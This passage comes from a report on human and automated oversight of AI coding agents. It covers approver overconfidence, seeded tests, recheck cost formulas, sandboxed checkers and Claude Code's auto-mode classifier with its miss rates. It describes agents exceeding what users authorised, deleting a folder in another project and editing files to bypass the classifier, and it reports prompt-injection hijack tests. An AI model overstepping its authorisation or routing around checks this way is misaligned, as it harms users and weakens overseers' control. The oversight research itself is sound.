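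All three groups predicted more accurately than the group without help. Feedback and considering the opposite also brought confidence closer to accuracy, but betting didn't do so reliably, perhaps because five cents was too little to care about. Considering the opposite was the most tiring, and people found it more complex than the alternatives.

People who received no help had the worst calibration, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than those in the feedback and considering-the-opposite groups rated theirs. Asking approvers whether they are overconfident is therefore a poor way to detect overconfidence.

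Looking for flaws also helps AI reviewers judge finished code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI models estimated whether an agent's work had succeeded. When they had to search for bugs first, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 to 30 points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model. The search roughly doubled the cost. The Claude model also got better at telling good work from bad, but the GPT model's ability to do this hardly changed, so even a large improvement in calibration may not help anyone find the mistakes.

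Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with 117 people who received an AI's advice. Feedback made people more accurate both before and after they saw the advice. They made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, but about as many as before when it was wrong. People given feedback were more inclined to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but they did worse when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. By analogy, feedback at an approval gate might reduce false rejections without reducing false approvals, especially if the agent presents everything with the same confidence.

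Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, estimate from an experiment with 121 people that adjusting people's self-confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. This is an upper limit, not the effect of any particular approval screen. Their simple models predicted people's self-confidence with 67% accuracy, so a team that wants to know how sure approvers are should still ask them.

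It is harder to give feedback on approvals than on income predictions, because somebody has to find out which approvals were right. Feedback on ordinary requests could increase overconfidence, because an approver who reads nothing would still be told that she was nearly always right.

Seeded tests avoid this problem. A monthly message might read: "You approved 12 of 20 harmful test actions. For nine of those, you put the risk at 2% or less." It should also include how many harmless test actions the approver refused, or she may improve her record by refusing everything. The feedback is meant to address both accuracy and confidence, and it takes little time to read. However, the approver has to answer the extra test requests, and whoever runs the gate has to write convincing ones.

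### A question for confident approvals

The screen below is an untested proposal. It adapts the technique of considering the opposite by prompting a confident approver to state what evidence would show that the action is wrong and whether they have examined it. Suppose an agent proposes `terraform destroy` to remove duplicate cloud resources, as in Grigorev's accident.

| What the screen shows or asks | What the approver might answer |
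|---|---|
| The user's request, the exact command, and the state file it will use | |
| Do you approve? How likely is it that this action is harmful, wrong or outside the task? | Yes. 1% |
| What evidence would show that this action is wrong? | The list of things it will delete includes something we still use |
| Have you examined that evidence? | No |
| Here is the list from Terraform. Do you still approve, and how likely is harm now? | No. 99% |

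The last three rows appear only if the approver says yes and puts the risk at 2% or less. The list has to come from Terraform, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistake the agent made. The program also records whether the approver opened the list, so there is evidence besides her claim to have examined it.

The question is based on Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that, in most cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they had never made a check that could reveal it. Asking what would reveal a defect might have led some of them to a better test, though it probably wouldn't have helped those who had the evidence and misread it. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers looked for inputs that would make an assertion fail, but mostly when they already suspected it was wrong. The question prompts people to look for such failures even when they suspect nothing.

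The question is meant to make the approver more accurate and less overconfident. Looking at the evidence may reveal the harm, and having to admit that she hasn't looked may make her less sure. Comparing her two estimates of the risk shows whether she became less sure.

Asking the question at every confident approval would take too long. The approver in the earlier example was sure about 800 of 1,000 requests, and at 30 seconds each, the question would take her nearly seven hours. A team would have to reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. Choosing those actions is part of the wider problem of deciding which requests reach a person at all.

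### How the question could fail

People may learn to answer the question without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forcing function can improve average results in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that even a long exchange could be mindless when the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. An approver who has typed "the tests would fail" 50 times is probably no longer looking for evidence. Some of this is visible in the log, for example if her answers are identical or she never opens what she names.

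Approvers may also understate their confidence. Once they notice that a stated risk of 2% brings up three more questions and 3% doesn't, many will say 3% to save time. This would spoil the confidence data, which would show fewer confident approvals even though people felt just as sure. A sudden cluster of answers just above the threshold would reveal this. To remove the incentive, the program could ask the same questions after a random share of all approvals, whatever the stated risk. It would then miss many confident approvals, but people would gain nothing by giving a false number.

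Even an approver who answers the question sincerely may name the wrong evidence, check it, find nothing and feel surer than before. For the invoice request, she might decide that a wrong recipient would be the warning sign, confirm that the auditor's address is correct, and send the raw rows. The question would then have made her more confident in a mistaken approval. Suggested answers might help, but if the agent writes them, they may leave out what it overlooked.

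The question could also cause false rejections, because imagining how a harmless action might be wrong may persuade a person to reject it. Finally, approvers may get tired of the question and click "don't ask again".

A team could test the question by randomly assigning approvers to the ordinary screen, the screen with the question, or a screen with a pause as long as answering the question takes. The pause is included because Buçinca and colleagues found that a 30-second wait worked about as well as their other forcing designs. If the question does no better than the pause, the extra time explains its benefit, and approvers don't need to type an answer.

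The team should use seeded tests to compare how many harmful actions each group confidently approves and how many harmless but frightening ones it refuses. If people catch 25% of the harmful actions with one screen and 40% with another, the team would need about 150 people per screen, each given one harmful test, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should repeat the comparison after a few months of use, because people take time to learn rote answers and ways around the threshold.

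## Choosing which approvals get a second check

Even with a good approval screen, people will approve some harmful actions. A second check, in which another person or an automated system reviews an approved action before it takes effect, could stop some of them. Few teams can recheck everything, so they need a rule for choosing. They could recheck the approvals the approver was unsure about, the ones she was confident about, the ones that could do the most damage, a random sample, or the ones an independent checker disagrees with.

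### When a recheck is worth its cost

A recheck takes time and sometimes blocks an action that was fine. It is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than these costs:

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the approved action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* is the share of harmful actions that the second check catches. On the right, *k* is the cost of doing the check, *w* is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and *B* is the cost of each such block.

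Suppose a recheck takes 5 minutes, catches 80% of harmful actions and blocks 2% of harmless ones, and each wrongful block wastes 20 minutes. Wrongful blocks add about 0.4 minutes to the average recheck, bringing it to 5.4 minutes. If a mistake could destroy a database and waste 40 hours of work, a recheck is worthwhile even if only 1 in 350 such approvals is harmful. If a mistake would only overwrite a scratch file that takes 10 minutes to recreate, a recheck is worthwhile only if at least 64% of such approvals are harmful.

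A team that can't do every worthwhile recheck should start with those where the left side exceeds the right by the most.

### How to spend 170 rechecks

The approver in the earlier example approved 970 of 1,000 proposals, including 15 harmful ones. She was sure about 800 of her approvals, of which 12 were harmful, and unsure about the other 170, of which 3 were harmful. Suppose her team can recheck 170 approvals, with the costs and catch rate above.

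| Approvals rechecked | Harmful ones among the 170 | Caught on average | Loss per harmful action that makes rechecking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 unsure ones | 3 | 2.4 | over 6.4 hours |
| 170 of the 800 sure ones, chosen at random | 2.6 | 2.0 | over 7.5 hours |
| A random sample of all approvals | 2.6 | 2.1 | over 7.3 hours |
| The 170 picked by a good risk screen | 12 | 9.6 | over 1.6 hours |

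A risk screen is any method of picking out dangerous approvals, such as a list of actions that are hard to undo or an automated checker. The one in the table picks out 170 approvals, including 12 of the 15 harmful ones.

Confidence is a poor way to choose which approvals to recheck here because it barely predicts which ones are harmful. About 1.8% of the unsure approvals are harmful, compared with 1.5% of the sure ones. Rechecking the unsure approvals instead of a random sample would catch only one more harmful action in every 3,400 proposals or so. Rechecking all 800 sure approvals would catch 9.6 harmful actions, as many as the risk screen, but would take nearly five times as many rechecks.

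Confidence would be a good filter if the approver were unsure about most of her mistakes. If 12 of the 15 harmful approvals were among the 170 unsure ones, rechecking those 170 would work as well as the risk screen, and the team wouldn't need to build the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reviewers came closest to this with the old display, when they were much less sure of their false approvals than of their correct ones. The new display removed that difference, so a team that uses confidence to choose rechecks should test the rule again whenever it changes the approval screen.

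Confident approvals are worth a second check when something else suggests danger. For example, a team could recheck an approval to delete a database if the approver is 99% sure but hasn't opened the list of what the command will delete.

Counting the harmful actions caught can also mislead, because some do far more damage than others. Suppose 100 of the 970 approvals are hard to undo, and two of those are harmful actions that would each cause 40 hours of lost time. The other 13 harmful actions would each cause one hour. Rechecking only those 100 approvals catches 1.6 harmful actions but saves 64 hours. The risk screen in the table catches 9.6, but if it finds large and small harms equally well, it saves about 60 hours and needs 70 more rechecks.

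A random sample catches few harmful actions, but it can reveal harm that the team's other rules miss. If the team rechecks 200 randomly chosen approvals that the risk screen did not select and finds no harmful action, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of such approvals are harmful. Using 20 of the 170 rechecks for a random sample would reduce the number of harmful actions caught by at most about one.

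These figures assume that the second check catches 80% of harmful actions, which is generous. The first approver caught only 25%. An equally skilled colleague who sees the same information might also catch 25%, or fewer, because the first approver has already caught the easiest cases. At 25%, the second check would catch only three harmful actions, even with the good risk screen. The second checker therefore needs more time than the first approver had, or different evidence.

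### A checker that sees what the command does

An automated checker can get different evidence by first running the command in isolation. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command in the workspace without network access. It records which files the command changed, which passwords it read and where it tried to connect. An AI reviewer compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

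Their example is the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and creates new ones. In one project it does only that, but in another the configuration file makes the same command also delete the source code and its history. A checker that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins, while checkers that relied on the text tended to block both versions or neither. On another set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, the harm rates were 6.7% for Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems.

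Caper can't safely test every command. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` deleted servers at Amazon, which a sandbox without network access can't reach. Caper would have detected only an attempted connection and the files the command had read. Those files would have included the old state file, so a careful reviewer might still have noticed the problem.

The checker also has to be good at catching the kind of harm that approvers miss. To match the risk screen in the example, it would have to flag 80% of the harmful approvals and no more than about 17% of the harmless ones. Two evaluations of Claude Code's auto mode differ widely on whether its AI reviewer, the classifier, could do this.

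In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. At those rates, it would flag about 12 of the 15 harmful approvals and 4 harmless ones. The team would need only 16 rechecks to catch about 10 harmful actions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the actions it received that went too far and 31.9% of those that were fine. At those rates, it would flag about 309 of the 970 approvals. Rechecking 170 of those would catch 2.0 harmful actions, slightly fewer than rechecking 170 approvals chosen at random.

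Ji and colleagues note that their requests differed fundamentally from ordinary use, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, the results show that a checker can be excellent at spotting plainly dangerous commands but useless for deciding how far an unclear request extends. A team should therefore test a checker on the mistakes its own approvers make. Even in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that people had refused but only 88% of those they had approved.

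### When to check during a long task

An early mistake in a long task can spoil everything that follows, so the timing of a check also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop and ask for confirmation.

The researchers began by watching eight people use agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and editing a picture. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end. But one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

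Zhou and colleagues turned this behaviour into a model that chooses the checks that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. If the user has confirmed everything up to one step, the expected time with the next check at a later step is:

Time to check + (chance of no error × time for the remaining steps) + sum over each possible first error of [its chance × (time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish)]

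The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for each check. It places checks closer together when the agent is unreliable and further apart when checking is slow. In a simulated 16-step task, it scheduled a confirmation after nearly every step if each step had a 70% chance of being right, and only at the end if each had a 99% chance.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its error at the same point both times.

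With the model's checks, people finished in 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the extra checks.

These results support checking early in a long task, but the model isn't designed to prevent serious harm. It measures only time, so emailing the wrong person counts the same as any other mistake that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before every high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

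The model also assumes that people judge correctly whenever they check. Once someone confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and searches only later ones for errors. If someone confidently approved a wrong step, every later search would miss the mistake. This is a realistic risk, since people failed to find an existing error in 5 of the 40 tasks that Zhou and colleagues initially observed.

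### Rules written in advance

People can also decide before the agent starts which actions it may never take. This could keep them from hastily approving one of those actions later, but only if they are willing to write firm rules.

Yan tested this in a simulated day. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an AI model forwarded to them. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

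| Who decided | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| An AI model, then the person | 44 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The rules did so badly because most of them only required the agent to ask the person. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the person approved them when asked. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no actions the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

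Some approvals also contradicted answers people had given about particular actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone had said the assistant should never take an action but then got a prompt to approve it because their rule was "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the prompt didn't enforce their original preference.

Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. But among the people who were randomly assigned, the gap between the rules group and the group that decided everything was even larger. The difference between the rules group and the AI group was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

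In the AI group, the AI screened actions for risk and passed all seven unrequested ones to the person, but people still approved 46% of them. Better screening couldn't have helped this group, because the weakness was in the human review that followed.

Narrower rules let people approve similar actions in advance without allowing everything a tool can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that offers such rules. When an agent asks to search a sales folder, the person can permit searches in that folder from then on. If the agent later tries to search the whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the person for approval again. It compares where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it.

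Sixteen people each used ConLeash for three tasks and an ordinary permission box for another three, with the order and tasks varied between people. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary box. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking, because the person had already approved something similar. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

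The study shows that people will use narrow permissions when these are easy to choose. It measured people's choices and opinions, not how many harmful actions they stopped, so it doesn't show that they will make fewer false approvals. A person can approve permissions that are too broad as confidently as they approve a single command.

People could also write their own prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 prohibitions into enforceable rules. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

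### How Claude Code approves actions automatically

Claude Code's auto mode reverses the usual order of a second check by having a classifier decide first and involving a person only in certain cases. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program first applies the user's rules, then allows most actions that only read information and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

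By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data elsewhere, downloading and running unknown code, changing live systems and deleting cloud storage in bulk. It also blocks `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's website. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch.

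Anthropic explained in March that a fast filter checks every action that reaches the classifier, and only the actions it flags get a slower review. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower review added, the system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

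A wrongful block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the program asks the person instead. If they approve the action, auto mode resumes. This is a sensible way to keep work moving, but it lets a person who approves out of habit overrule the classifier on the kind of action it was meant to stop. The prompt should explain why the classifier blocked the action, and a team might want a colleague to answer it.

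### The record in real use

The best available data on auto mode in real use still come from the flagged sessions described earlier, from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show how often harm occurs in each mode, because they depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and ten sessions in each caused serious harm, all of which the system flagged. If it flagged a total of 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule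 it out.

Users also chose their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic advised users, and still advises them, to review high-stakes changes themselves. If users followed this advice, more of the manual sessions would have involved live databases and other systems where serious harm is possible. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar sessions to each mode and have reviewers who don't know the mode check all of them, or a random sample, for harm.

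Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason for caution. When it announced these results, it also promoted auto mode for longer unattended work and reported that business users who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic did hire outside testers. One of them, Trajectory Labs, used hidden instructions in 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models running in auto mode, and every attempt failed. But those tests didn't measure whether auto mode prevents ordinary mistakes better than a careful person would.

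In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, mostly because they were edits to project files. Agents sometimes edited these files to do what they would normally have done with a command. Across all actions, auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

*Options, Not Clicks* found something similar when it replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Auto mode stopped 6 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved, while ConLeash detected 278. This comparison favours ConLeash because the paper used ConLeash's own definition of going too far, and many of those actions may have been harmless. But one deleted a folder in a different project from the one the agent was working on, which many users would want to know about beforehand.

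Willison doubts that any classifier can stop certain attacks. For example, a software package might come with instructions to download files before running its tests, and the download might secretly copy the user's data. He would like more independent tests, and prefers to limit what agents can reach. Limiting their reach lowers the possible loss in the recheck formula, so the user depends less on anyone noticing the danger.

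Some teams already combine several of these methods. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at the self-driving car company Nuro who use auto mode but forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. One of them also switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, so he can read each review before it goes out.

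### Long runs of approvals

A team could also recheck some approvals after a long unbroken run of them, or hand the work to a fresh reviewer. Both proposals are untested and based mainly on Anthropic's finding that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A long run of approvals isn't suspicious in itself. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, however carefully she reads them. The run is only a reason to check a few of her recent approvals, preferably before they take effect.

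Handing approvals to another reviewer could be worthwhile even if it restores only a little attention. If 2% of requests are harmful, the next 50 will contain about one, and raising the catch rate from 5% to 17% would stop an extra 0.12 harmful actions on average. If the handover takes ten minutes, it is worthwhile when a typical harmful action does harm equivalent to losing more than about 83 minutes. But the new reviewer won't know what the agent has already done, and may miss dangers that the first reviewer would have recognised.

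The people doing second checks can also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls with every review beyond a certain number. With that number set at 25, sending the reviewer 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. The simulation assumes that people tire in this way, so it shows the possible effect of fatigue but not whether it occurs. In the 1,000-proposal example, if 800 rechecks lowered the catch rate from 80% to 40%, rechecking every sure approval would catch 4.8 harmful actions, half as many as the risk screen would with 170 rechecks.

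A team could test either proposal by randomly varying when the audit or handover happens and placing a seeded test soon afterwards. The test should include some dangers that are obvious from the command and some that depend on earlier steps, because a fresh reviewer may catch more of the obvious ones and fewer of the others.

### Testing a rule before adopting it

A team can compare the five rules without changing how anyone works. For a few weeks, it records which approvals each rule would have selected, and uses seeded tests to see which rules would have selected the harmful actions that approvers missed.

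| Rule | What to test | When to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure approvals | How many of the missed test actions the approver was unsure about | Their share is well above the share of all approvals that are unsure (17.5% in the example) |
| Confident approvals | Whether a second sign, such as unopened evidence, separates missed test actions from harmless ones | The combination picks far more missed actions than a random sample of the same size |
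| High-consequence actions | Whether the team's list covers past accidents and severe test actions with ordinary-looking commands | The loss it would prevent exceeds the cost of the rechecks |
| Random sample | How many harmful test actions the second checker catches | The team needs to know what its other rules miss |
| Checker disagrees | How many of the missed test actions the checker flags, and how many harmless twins | It flags many more of the harmful actions than of the twins |

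The team needs about 80 missed actions for each rule to distinguish a rule that picks 80% of missed actions from one that picks 60%. If approvers catch 25% of seeded tests, the team would need roughly 107 tests to get 80 misses. It can apply every rule to the same misses, so it doesn't need new tests for each one.

The second checkers need testing too. They should see the test actions that approvers missed, mixed with harmless ones, including some that look frightening. They should not know how confident the approver was. The results give the catch rate and the rate of wrongful blocks for the recheck formula.

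The team should then try the best rule in a random half of its sessions, because approvers may become less careful once they know someone will check after them. In the example, the risk screen and its rechecks reduce the harmful actions that get through from 15 to 5.4. If the approver relaxed and caught only 10% of harmful actions instead of 25%, about 6.5 would get through. The second check would still be useful, but a team that counted only the harmful actions it caught would think the check had improved, because that count would rise from 9.6 to 11.5.
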